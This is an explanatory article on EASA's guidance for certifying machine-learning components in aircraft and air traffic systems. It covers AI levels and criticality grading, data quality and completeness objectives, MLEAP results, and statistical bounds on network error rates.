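EASA grades each objective twice, once by criticality and once by how much authority the system has. For criticality, it uses the same three grades as DO-178C:

- The developer should meet the objective with independence.
- The developer should meet the objective, but without the need for independence.
- The developer decides whether to meet it.

In a hypothetical example, EASA grades an objective "with independence" at level A, "should meet" at level C and "developer decides" at level D. The work is the same at levels A and C, but at level A a second person has to check it. At level D the developer may omit the work.

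EASA applies the learning objectives to learned components at level D as well, whereas Dmitriev and colleagues think the existing objectives are enough at that level.

The grades are based on judgement. Those in DO-178C are too, but engineers have used them on real aircraft for decades. Nobody has comparable experience with grades for data collection or training.

The other scale is the AI level, which describes how a system and its user share decisions and actions.

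| AI level | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance to the human | The user, with the system's support | The user |
| 2, human-AI teaming | The user, or the system under the user's direction and oversight | The user or the system, and the user can override the system at any time |
| 3A, advanced automation with a human safeguard | The system | The system, while the user monitors remotely |
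| 3B, advanced automation without supervision | The system | The system |

Level 1 divides into 1A, where the system augments what the user can do, and 1B, where it helps the user choose between decisions or actions. Level 2 divides into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). Issue 02 covers levels 1 and 2, and some of its objectives apply only from 1B, 2A or 2B upwards. If the imaginary objective applied only from 1B, a developer of a 1A system would not have to meet it, however critical the system was.

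EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of criticality, and notes that even a 1A application could be safety critical. A cockpit display that outlines the runway in a camera picture is at level 1A if the pilot makes every decision and moves every control. But if crews rely on the outline to land in fog, outlining a taxiway by mistake could be hazardous, which calls for DAL B. A system that adjusts the cabin lights by itself, and that the crew can override, is at AI level 2, but its failure would cause some discomfort at worst, so it needs DAL D or E.

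EASA grades by both authority and criticality. If it used authority alone, it would examine the lighting system more closely than the runway display. It could also overlook whether the crew can tell what the lighting system is doing and stop it if it considered only criticality.

In practice, AI level and criticality often rise together. The runway sign reader went from level D as an adviser to level B or A as an autonomous taxiing system. EASA also considers both when a developer can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. The higher either one is, the more likely the developer will have to add protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup.

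EASA still uses this double grading. Its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities says that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the reliance placed on the system (EASA, 2026). The paper also includes a level 0, for systems that automatically gather and analyse information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

### Where the objectives stop

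Objectives are graded up to level A, but EASA will not necessarily accept a learned component at that level. Both EASA and the committee set upper limits on the level that depend on how the model learns. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with the right answers attached. In unsupervised learning, it learns patterns from examples without answers. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error from rewards.

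| Type of learning | EASA, Issue 02 (March 2024) | ED-324/ARP6983, seventh draft (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, airborne | Up to level C | Up to level C |
| Supervised, air traffic (AL scale) | Up to AL 4 | Up to AL 3 |
| Supervised, air traffic (SWAL scale) | Up to SWAL 3 | Up to SWAL 2 |
| Unsupervised | Level D, AL 5 or SWAL 4 only | Not covered |
| Reinforcement | Not covered | Not covered |

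EASA and the committee set the same limits on supervised learning for aircraft, but EASA's limit for air traffic software is one level lower. This is odd because EASA's table of objectives puts DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2 in the same column, so a learned component could have to meet the same objectives in both settings but be acceptable only in aircraft. The difference will matter if EASA accepts the standard as a means of compliance, as *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* predicts. Unless EASA raises its limit, a company could then follow the standard for an air traffic tool at SWAL 2 and still be unable to get it approved.

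The limits apply to the learned component, not to the whole function. Durand and colleagues' landing system would pass because its learned part only detects the runway and needs level C, even though a wrong pitch angle could destroy the aircraft. The advisory and safety monitor versions of the runway sign reader would also pass, but the autonomous version would not. For now, EASA does not let designers lower the level of any item inside a learned component, which would be one way around the limits.

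EASA stops at level C because operators have little experience with components built under its guidance, and some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels still have no agreed way to show compliance. It sets a lower limit for unsupervised learning because those methods are even less mature, and gives as an example the generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model may do on new data. The committee similarly wants to keep the uncertainties of a new technology out of functions whose failure would be worse than major, and it excludes learning in service to limit the risk further.

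Some of these obstacles may take longer to remove than others. Researchers can work on the missing methods now, and EASA's MLEAP project has already studied generalisation, data completeness and robustness. Operating experience will take longer to build up because no authority has publicly certified a learned component for a cockpit. EASA intends to revisit the limits once there is more experience, but it hasn't said how much would be enough.

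### The state of the rules in December 2026

EASA has started to turn its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act lists requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules have to take them into account.

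The proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA wants it to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", as quoted in AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will still initially cap how critical an AI system may be, though it doesn't name the levels there. It also rules out learning in service for safety-related systems, but developers may retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

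NPA 2025-07 is a general framework that EASA has yet to connect to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned to publish a second proposal in 2026 to do this. In September, Ryan said that it was still to come and that the comments on the first proposal were still unanswered. As of early December, there is no public sign of the second proposal.

Work on the concept paper has moved faster. On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to AI that works from explicit rules or logic, and to AI level 3. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August and calls this the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The announcement describes new techniques and more authority for the system, but does not mention higher criticality. Since AI level and criticality are separate scales, EASA could extend its guidance to aircraft with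 no pilot on board and still keep learned components out of levels A and B.

The joint standard is late. The committee, which dates from 2019, received about 1,800 comments in SAE International's first ballot, which ended in April 2025. When EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, the committee planned to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish the standard in June. Early in December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Reports with supporting information and worked examples, and a study of what reinforcement learning would need, are due in June 2027. The August 2025 draft leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is covering in separate reports.

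### Objections from pilots and developers

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the European proposals may allow too much. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could give AI systems "operational authority, even limited", in safety-critical settings. This objection applies to all of AI level 2, because a level 2 system may choose and carry out actions while the user supervises. A stricter limit on criticality would only partly address it, since the association is concerned about who decides as well as how severe a failure could be.

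The association also wants authorities to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. It is reasonable to require equal safety, but requiring the same objectives would be weaker than the pilots presumably intend, because meeting some of those objectives provides little evidence about a network.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said that EASA expects no approvals of level 2 or 3A AI systems before 2035, and none at level 3B until 2050. He advised training organisations to concentrate on level 1 for now.

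A more practical complaint from developers is that EASA tells them what to show but not how to show it. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center note that EASA names no tools or processes for meeting its objectives and gives little help in turning assumptions about a whole system into requirements for a learned component. EASA's concept paper does suggest possible means of compliance for many objectives, and EASA expects research and industry standards to supply the rest. The joint standard is meant to be one of the main sources, so while it is delayed, developers have to invent methods without knowing whether EASA will accept them.

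Werner and colleagues developed a method and tried it on a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The system relies on precalculated tables that are too large for current avionics to store easily, so it uses neural networks to compress them. The method produced a more detailed operational design domain than earlier attempts at the same task. It addresses seven of EASA's objectives, but the team says a complete assurance case would have to address many more.

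## Managing data as a design artefact

Much of the new work in EASA's W-shaped process concerns data. Werner and colleagues say existing standards fall short because development has shifted from requirements-driven to data-driven. Engineers can't break a requirement such as "find the runway" into rules detailed enough to code, so they supply examples instead.

Leaving wet runways out of the examples is like omitting rain from a specification, and labelling a taxiway as a runway is like writing an error into it. The developer therefore needs to control the data as they would a design document. EASA's objectives cover the steps of this work in order.

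### Defining the conditions

A hypothetical landing aid finds the runway in camera images during the last 4 km of an approach. Under EASA's objective DA-03, the developer should define the parameters of the component's operational design domain and trace them to the conditions in which the whole system operates. In this example, the domain has five parameters, each divided into four bins.

| Parameter | Bins |
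|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | Under 1 km, 1–2 km, 2–3 km, 3–4 km |
| Light | High sun, low sun, twilight, night |
| Weather | Clear, haze, rain, snow |
| Runway markings | Fresh, worn, covered in tyre rubber, partly repainted |
| Surroundings | Grass, bare soil, buildings, water |

A real domain would have more parameters. EASA suggests adding camera properties such as contrast and blur from vibration. The range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another.

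The component's ranges need not match the system's. If the network performs badly in snow, the developer can leave snow out of the component's domain, but the system then needs another way to land in snow. Occasionally the component's range is wider than the system's. For instance, training on images taken up to 5 km away might improve performance at 4 km.

Under DA-07, experts review whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete. This review matters because most later checks compare the data with the list of parameters. The list above omits dirt on the lens, so a data set with no examples of a dirty lens could pass every check based on it.

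### Writing requirements for the data

Objective DA-04 is to define the quality requirements that data must meet before use. EASA starts from ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases. The left column below follows EASA's list, and the right column gives requirements a developer of the landing aid might write.

| Subject | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the intended use | All images come from forward-facing cameras on approaches |
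| Origin | Each image has a recorded flight, airport, camera and date |
| Annotation | Labellers mark the four corners of the landing surface to within 3 pixels and leave out paved overruns |
| Format, accuracy and resolution | Images have 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, and distances are accurate to 10 m |
| Traceability | The developer can recreate each training image from the original file |
| Protection from corruption | File checksums match after every transfer |
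| Completeness and representativeness | Each bin has at least 500 images, and the share of each kind of weather is within one percentage point of airline records |
| Independence of the data sets | No flight supplies images to both the training set and the test set |

EASA also wants confidence that the data will still apply when the component is in use, since airports repaint runways and put up buildings. It expects data quality requirements to become stricter as criticality rises.

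DA-05 covers the processing the component will need in service. Suppose the landing aid also takes the aircraft's height as an input, and the developer scales heights from 0 to 4,000 feet to numbers from 0 to 1 for training, so 1,000 feet becomes 0.25. If the avionics team later writes code that scales from 0 to 5,000 feet, the same height becomes 0.2, which the network learned to treat as 800 feet. Each piece of software could pass its own tests, so the scaling has to be a requirement on both.

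### Collecting, labelling and preparing

For DM-01, the developer identifies sources and collects data that fit the domain and the quality requirements. If an outside supplier provides the data, EASA lets the developer treat a later point in the supply chain as the origin, as long as the developer explains how the supplier managed the data before that point.

DM-02 covers labels. The developer writes the labelling rules, then revises and reviews them. Without a rule about paved overruns, for example, two careful labellers could put the end of the same runway hundreds of metres apart, and the network would learn a position in between. If a contractor does the labelling, the developer has to specify the required quality.

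DM-03 to DM-05 cover data preparation. The developer defines the operations (DM-03) and documents the cleaning (DM-04). Where the method needs it, the developer also documents how raw values are converted into more useful ones (DM-05), for example by calculating speed from positions and times. Many image networks don't need this last step because they learn useful features themselves.

Cleaning a data set can damage it. EASA lists the removal of supposed outliers as a source of error, along with faulty sensors, reliance on a single source, and the use of different cameras in development and service. An almost white image could come from a broken camera or from low sun on a wet runway. A script that deletes all such images removes one of the conditions the landing aid most needs to be trained on. EASA therefore wants the developer to be able to trace every data set back to its source and reproduce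 each operation.

### Splitting the data

DM-06 requires separate training, validation and test sets. EASA says that this separation could be looser in low-criticality applications, where an authority might accept some shared data between the test set and the other two, but that in safety-related applications the test set should have no data point in common with the others. EASA doesn't say which rule applies to a level D function with a minor safety effect. The cautious reading is that the stricter rule applies, and keeping the sets apart takes little effort anyway.

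Requiring the training and test sets to have no data point in common is a weak condition for video. A camera that takes 25 images a second produces 1,500 images during a one-minute approach, and neighbouring images are almost identical. If a developer assigns images at random and puts 80% in the training set, 96% of the test images will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). The network could then score well by memorising the approach. Assigning whole flights to one set or another avoids this. Assigning whole airports is stricter, because it tests whether the network can find a runway that is absent from the training data.

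### Complete or representative

Under DM-07, the developer should verify the data throughout the process. The two hardest properties to verify are completeness and representativeness. A data set is complete if it covers the whole operational design domain in enough detail. It is representative if its examples are independent samples, in the same proportions as the inputs the component will receive in service.

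A data set can have either property without the other. Suppose 1% of landings take place in snow. If a developer picks 10,000 images at random from airline flights, about 100 will show snow, so the set is representative. But snow can occur with 256 combinations of the other four parameters (4 × 4 × 4 × 4), and at least 156 of those combinations will have no image.

Another developer collects ten images for each of the 1,024 combinations of all five parameters. This set is complete at the chosen level of detail, but a quarter of its images show snow. If the network misses 5% of runways in snow and 0.1% otherwise, its error rate on this set is about 1.3%. In service, where snow is much rarer, it would be about 0.15%. The developer can correct the figure by weighting each result by how often its conditions occur, but only with reliable information about those frequencies. According to EASA,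 the lack of such information is also one of the main difficulties in assessing completeness.

For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare the data with the expected distribution. The developer should choose the test in advance, to avoid picking one because it gives the desired result. These tests can't establish that the data is complete. If 1% of images are expected to show snow, 37% of random sets of 100 images would contain none, so a test would not reject a set without snow.

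The tests are also not enough on their own for images, since no list of parameters can describe every possible background. For images, EASA describes a discriminator, a function that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the intended conditions. The developer checks that it gives high values for suitable data and low values for unsuitable data. The discriminator needs no labels, so checking it takes fairly little effort.

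### Counting combinations for the landing aid

One way EASA suggests to assess completeness is to divide the domain into boxes, one for each combination of parameter bins, and count the examples in each. The landing aid has five parameters of four bins each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 boxes. With ten such parameters it would have more than a million, so describing the domain in more detail makes it harder to find examples for every box.

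Software testers often reduce such numbers with pairwise coverage, in which every value of each parameter occurs at least once with every value of every other parameter. The five parameters form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 in total. One test case covers ten of them, so no fewer than 16 cases could be enough, and for this example 16 are. They can be arranged so that these four are the only ones with low sun:

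| Distance | Light | Weather | Markings | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | Low sun | Haze | Covered in rubber | Water |
| 1–2 km | Low sun | Clear | Partly repainted | Buildings |
| 2–3 km | Low sun | Snow | Fresh | Bare soil |
| 3–4 km | Low sun | Rain | Worn | Grass |

Across the 16 cases, low sun occurs with every distance, kind of weather, state of the markings and kind of surroundings. But low sun and rain occur together only once, more than 3 km from the runway. All 16 cases could pass even if glare from a wet runway blinded the camera in the last kilometre.

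The five parameters allow 640 combinations of three values, and the 16 cases cover only 160 of them. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 cases, covering every combination of four values takes at least 256, and covering every combination of all five takes 1,024. Pairwise coverage is still much better than listing each condition separately, as the requirements for the runway sign data did, because four cases would be enough to satisfy such a list. It works best for faults triggered by only one or two conditions. A developer of conventional software can sometimes inspect the code to see how many conditions interact, but can't determine this by inspecting a network's weights.

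A single case, such as low sun and rain at close range, also covers countless different images, and counting cases can't establish how many images are enough.

### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find practical ways to meet its harder objectives. According to EASA, the project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union's research programme. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Their final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), uses three aviation applications.

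| Application | Performance target | Did the data methods help? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech in several accents | At most 10% of words wrong | No useful results from numerical representations of speech |
| Finding dents and lightning damage in images of aircraft | 95% accuracy | Partly, for images |
| Replacing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones | Complete fit to the tables | Partly, for tables with few parameters |

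The team reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. It tried the methods on small practice data sets, then on larger familiar ones, and finally on the aviation data. EASA's concept paper describes four of the methods:

- Principal component analysis compresses each example to two or three numbers and plots them. Empty areas suggest missing data.
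- Graph-based analysis sorts examples by combinations of features and shows how unevenly the data are spread across them.
- Entropy-based analysis looks for regions so complex that the data set probably has too few examples of them.
- Sample-wise similarity compares one data set with another, such as the training set with the test set.

No method was enough by itself. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues explain in *MLEAP*, the project summary, that most of the methods were designed for other purposes and gave little direct, measurable information about either property. None could isolate even some of the factors the team had identified, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. The team still called the results encouraging and rejected few of the methods.

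EASA expects a complete data set to fill a principal component analysis plot evenly and treats clusters as a possible warning. But a representative data set should have clusters, because most flights take place in ordinary weather. An expert therefore has to decide whether each cluster reflects the real world or careless collection.

MLEAP's results show that DM-07 is harder to apply than it looks. A developer can give an authority plots and counts, but there is no agreed score above which a data set is complete, so two competent reviewers could disagree about the same evidence. That may be tolerable while approvals are few and EASA's own specialists handle each one, but it is a poor basis for a routine process.

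MLEAP recommends using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect before training, and using the model's mistakes after training to find where the data fall short. Using the mistakes this way fits DM-08, which calls for a check that the domain and the data sets were appropriate. But if the model fails on test images of rubber-covered markings and the developer moves those images into the training set, the developer needs new test images to find out whether the change worked.

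### Errors in the labels

A test set measures how often a model disagrees with the labels. That equals the model's error rate only if the labels are right, and in widely used research data many are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. The researchers used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and paid people online to check them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

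A more recent data set has the same problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contained errors in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers widely used to compare language models. A manufacturer with trained labellers and a review process should achieve a lower error rate than these data sets, but the targets in aviation are also far stricter.

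The imagined landing system of Durand and colleagues has a target of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. If each test image represents one approach and 3.3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect network will disagree with 330 labels out of 10,000. A network that meets the target will disagree with about 331, which is too small a difference for anyone to tell the two networks apart from their scores.

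The developer can recheck every disagreement by hand, which removes most of the false errors but misses the images on which the network and the label are wrong in the same way. Suppose the labellers mistook a taxiway for the runway in 20 of the 10,000 images, and made the same mistake in the training data. The network learns the mistake, the test counts its answers as correct, and the measured error rate is zero. The true rate is one in 500, or 20 times the target. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this effect in larger models, which reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did.

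A second labeller helps most when both labellers make unrelated mistakes. If each mislabels 1% of images at random, both will be wrong on only one image in 10,000. In practice, both will probably struggle with the same foggy images. A better check for the landing aid would compare the labels with a different source of truth, such as where the runway should appear given its surveyed position and the aircraft's recorded position.

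### Synthetic data

Developers can fill gaps in a dataset with artificial examples. EASA mentions two kinds. Augmented data are existing images that the developer has rotated, flipped or cropped, and synthetic data come from a simulator or another model.

Augmentation is an easy way to produce more images, but they add less than the same number of new photographs would. Turning one photograph into 50 doesn't add a new airport, and if some of the 50 go into the training set and others into the test set, the two sets are no longer independent. Some changes also produce images of things that don't exist. Flipping a photograph of a runway mirrors the numbers painted on it, which might not harm a network that only finds runways but would harm one that reads the numbers.

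A simulator can produce conditions that are rare or dangerous to photograph, such as an approach in heavy snow with the aircraft far off course. Its labels are usually correct because the simulation specifies exactly where the runway is. EASA nevertheless says the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the aircraft's normal flight. A network could learn to depend on a feature of the simulator's images, such as unnaturally sharp runway edges, and testing it on more images from the same simulator would not reveal this.

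EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate an existing, more demanding model, as the ACAS Xu networks imitate lookup tables. The entire test set may come from the original model. The developer has to record how accurate the original is (SU-01), because the surrogate can reproduce its errors, and deal with any further uncertainty the imitation adds (SU-02).

EASA sets no test that a simulator must pass for the landing aid. As a reasonable test, the developer could recreate 200 real approaches in the simulator, with the same airport, light, weather and flight path, and run the network on both versions. The network should fail in the same places and for the same reasons in both. Similar overall error rates would not be enough to show this, since the network might miss ten runways in the real images and ten different ones in the simulated images.

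This comparison requires real images, and developers want synthetic data mostly for conditions where they have none. If the simulator matches reality in light and moderate snow, it is probably fairly good in heavy snow too, but that is an extrapolation. A developer could support it with measurements of how falling snow scatters light, or with a few real flights in heavy snow reserved for this purpose. If neither is possible, it is safer to leave heavy snow out of the operational design domain.

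## Training a model and verifying it

Once the data are ready, the developer of the landing aid can train a network. EASA has sixteen objectives for this stage, LM-01 to LM-16. The first is to describe the model's architecture, and the last is to confirm that verification of the trained model is complete. Based on EASA's grading table, eight appear to be optional at level D.

| Objective | What the developer does | Optional at level D? |
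|---|---|---|
| LM-01 | Describes the model's architecture | No |
| LM-02 | Writes the requirements for training | No |
| LM-03 | States how far the evidence relies on the training software and hardware, and qualifies them to match | Yes |
| LM-04 | Gives a numerical generalisation bound | Yes |
| LM-05 | Records the result of training | No |
| LM-06 | Documents any later simplification of the model and its effects | Yes |
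| LM-07 | Balances bias against variance and shows that training is reproducible | Yes |
| LM-08 | Shows that the chosen model's bias and variance are within limits | Yes |
| LM-09 | Measures performance on the test set | No |
| LM-10 | Tests the model against its requirements | No |
| LM-11 | Analyses the stability of the learning algorithm | Yes |
| LM-12 | Verifies the stability of the trained model over the whole operational design domain | No |
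| LM-13 | Verifies robustness in adverse conditions | No |
| LM-14 | Checks the generalisation bound with the test set | Yes |
| LM-15 | Describes the final model | No |
| LM-16 | Confirms that verification is complete | Yes |

Most of the early decisions fall under LM-02. Before training, the developer chooses the type of model, the learning algorithm and the method for setting the initial weights. The developer also sets limits for bias, variance, stability and robustness, and states the performance expected on each data set. A developer who set these limits after seeing the results could pick ones the model already met.

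LM-02 also covers the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. EASA wants the developer to explain how the loss function relates to the performance that matters in service. For the landing aid, an obvious choice is the distance in pixels between the estimated and true corners of the runway. But one pixel covers eight times as many metres at 4 km as at 500 m, so a network with a small average error in pixels could still give poor position estimates early in the approach.

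During training, the developer records how the error falls (LM-05). Some teams then shrink the network by removing weights (pruning) or storing them with fewer digits (quantisation). If shrinking the network could change its behaviour, they must do it before the final tests, so that the tests cover the smaller network (LM-06).

Durand and colleagues list what a developer needs, besides the same data, to repeat a training run exactly: the split between training and validation data, the architecture and settings, the initial weights, the seeds of the random number generators, and the versions of the software and hardware. They would require an applicant to keep only the finished model and the test set under strict control, because those two are enough to rebuild the model and check its performance. That is reasonable for a model that never changes, but if the developer later retrains it for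 new airports and can't repeat the original run, they will struggle to tell the effect of the new data from chance.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the end of a runway is at pixel 500 in an image. A team trains a simple model and a complex one five times each, on different samples of the same kind of data, and uses each resulting model to estimate the position.

| Training run | Simple model | Complex model |
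|---|---|---|
| 1 | 506 | 492 |
| 2 | 505 | 509 |
| 3 | 507 | 500 |
| 4 | 506 | 495 |
| 5 | 506 | 504 |
| Bias (average error) | 6 | 0 |
| Variance (average squared distance from the model's own mean) | 0.4 | 37.2 |
| Average squared error | 36.4 | 37.2 |

The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which is 36 + 0.4 = 36.4 for the simple model and 0 + 37.2 = 37.2 for the complex one. The models are about equally inaccurate but need different remedies. More data would probably bring the complex model's answers closer together, but it would do little for the simple model, which can't represent the right function.

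EASA wants a type of model just complex enough for low bias. It accepts a simpler model with higher bias if the model still meets its performance requirements, because simpler models are easier to train and explain and may do better on new data.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, divide the error differently. Approximation error arises when no model of the chosen type fits the target, and estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample. They add optimisation error, which arises when training stops at weights that are not the best even for the training data. The faulty two-altimeter network had no approximation error, since changing one weight from 1 to 2 gives exactly the right function. The developer would have to find out whether its examples were poor or its training stopped at the wrong weights.

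To estimate variance, the developer retrains the model on altered versions of the data. Bootstrapping draws a new set at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and the jack-knife leaves out one piece at a time. Daedalean used both methods in EASA's worked example, a camera-based landing system, to check that the scores stayed similar and that a small change in the data did not harm performance.

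EASA's suggested method for LM-08 measures bias as the mean of the errors on the training data, and variance as the spread of those errors. A network that had memorised every training image would score zero on both, even if it were useless on new images. To meet LM-08, Daedalean instead retrained on various subsets of the data, which is a better test. Evaluation on the test set under LM-09 would still catch a network that had memorised its training images.

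### Stability and robustness

LM-11 and LM-12 use the word "stability" for different things. For LM-11, which concerns the learning algorithm, the developer changes something about training, such as a few images, some labels or the random starting weights, and checks whether the resulting networks still behave alike. LM-12 concerns one finished network. The developer keeps the weights fixed, disturbs the inputs (with sensor noise, for example) and checks whether the network's outputs stay close to what they were.

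A training algorithm could produce almost the same network every time, but that network could fail to detect the runway whenever the camera adds a little noise. With another algorithm, only one of ten training runs might produce a network that copes with noise. The developer can install that network, but will face the same odds when retraining for the next update.

Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) found a possible sign of the second problem in a landing study for the FAA, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. They combined several networks with the same architecture and training, and expected them to agree closely. The networks disagreed more than expected, which the team thought might show some instability.

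For LM-13, EASA wants tests in difficult conditions inside the operational design domain, such as fog or snow, and tests on inputs from outside the domain. It also wants adversarial tests to find inputs that disrupt the network's behavior but are unrelated to its requirements. A search algorithm can look for such inputs as an attacker would. The developer can add them to the training data and retrain, but this produces a new network, which needs testing from the start.

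No practical number of tests can cover every small disturbance. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels contains 786,432 values. If noise can leave each value unchanged or move it one step up or down, the number of possible noisy versions of the image has more than 375,000 digits. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover all of them at once, but EASA considers current methods limited to the neighbourhood of particular inputs. Proof is easier for networks with few inputs, such as spacecraft controllers. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) presents a method for assessing such controllers without random samples.

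Daedalean's evidence on robustness in the worked example is more modest than the text of LM-13. It includes saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer. The FAA study made them by blurring small squares of the image and measuring how much the answer changed. A map can reveal, for example, that a network relies on trees beside the runway. But Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that it can only provide evidence that the network uses the right features, not certainty about new images.

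### What a held-out test can prove

A network that misses 0.5% of the runways in its test images may have been lucky. The Hoeffding inequality limits how lucky. For a fixed model and *n* independent test samples, each scored from 0 (right) to 1 (wrong), the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most

e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, this chance has to be 0.05, which gives ε = √(ln 20 / 2n). With 10,000 samples, ε = √(2.996 / 20,000) = 0.0122, or 1.22 percentage points. The network that missed 0.5% in the test might therefore miss up to 1.72% in service. (EASA defines the generalisation gap as a difference in either direction. The limit then doubles to 2e^(−2nε²) and the margin becomes 1.36 points.)

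A margin of one in 100,000 requires ln 20 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) samples, or about 15 billion (18 billion for a gap in either direction). A camera that takes six images a second would need 79 years to collect 15 billion images, and they would not be independent. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic about rare errors because it also has to hold for a model that is wrong half the time, whose test score varies far more by chance. If the network makes no errors in the test, a simpler calculation works. A network with error rate *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

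| Independent test samples | Hoeffding margin, 95% confidence | Highest plausible error rate after a test without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.22% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 0.0003% |
| 15 billion | 0.001% | 0.00000002% |

About 300,000 samples without an error are enough to support an error rate of one in 100,000. If one error occurs, the number needed rises to about 474,000. The hypothetical landing system of Durand and colleagues, with its target of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, would need about 30,000 approaches without a miss. A well-funded project could collect that much data, but the equivalent requirement in flight hours is much harder to meet at the stricter criticality levels.

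All these figures are valid only if the team fixes the model before seeing the test data, the samples are independent, and they come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. In EASA's example, Daedalean met the first condition by having separate groups create the training and test sets and keeping the developers away from the test set. The other two are harder to meet for a camera, because neighbouring images are nearly identical and nobody has a complete list of what the camera will see.

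### Why bounds based on complexity are so loose

A developer who breaks the first condition can calculate how much wider the margin must be. If a team tries 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best, that network may have scored highest by luck. To allow for this, the team has to divide the permitted 5% chance of being wrong among the 1,000 networks, which widens the margin from 1.22 to 2.23 percentage points.

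Training is a far larger search of the same kind. A network with a million 32-bit weights is one of 2^(32,000,000) possible networks. If the team measures its error rate on the 10,000 images used to train it, the same formula gives a margin of over 3,000 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

Counting settings exaggerates the problem, since many settings of the weights give the same answers. A better measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the largest number of points that a type of model can separate into two groups in every possible way. A straight line can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so its VC dimension is 3. In the form that EASA gives, a model with VC dimension *d* that learned from *n* examples has, with probability 1 − δ, a generalisation gap below

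√( (*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n* )

For the straight line and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 5.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, a bound tight enough to be informative. For a network with a VC dimension of one million and ten million training images, the bound is 55 points, and lowering it to one point would take about 124 billion images.

The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every model of the given type and every possible distribution of data. Large networks can memorise images with random labels, so the bound has to allow for a network that learned nothing useful. In practice, training on sensible data tends to find networks that do well on new images, but the formula doesn't account for this.

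Researchers have improved on it by using facts about the trained network, such as how far a program can compress the network without making its answers worse. The results are still far from what aviation needs. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a 2019 bound by Zhou and others that guarantees just over 5% accuracy on ImageNet for a network with a measured accuracy of 65%.

EASA therefore allows developers to use bounds from testing for now, as long as they have a large test set in addition to the training data. The developer can calculate the Hoeffding margin before running a test, because it depends only on the number of samples and the confidence level. That calculation can serve for LM-04, and the test itself then serves for LM-14. Balduzzi and colleagues would keep the complexity bounds as a secondary check for networks that are larger than necessary. They compare testing bounds to running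 a program and complexity bounds to analysing its code, and they only had time for the testing bounds.

### From network errors to landing errors

A safety assessor can use a bound on a network's errors only if it leads to a failure rate for the system. EASA and Daedalean worked on how to get from one to the other in two joint studies called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). EASA credits the first, in 2020, with the W-shaped process, which the companies and authorities have used since. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the public edition of the second study, adds a safety assessment that covers the ordinary software around a network, including filters that combine its outputs over time.

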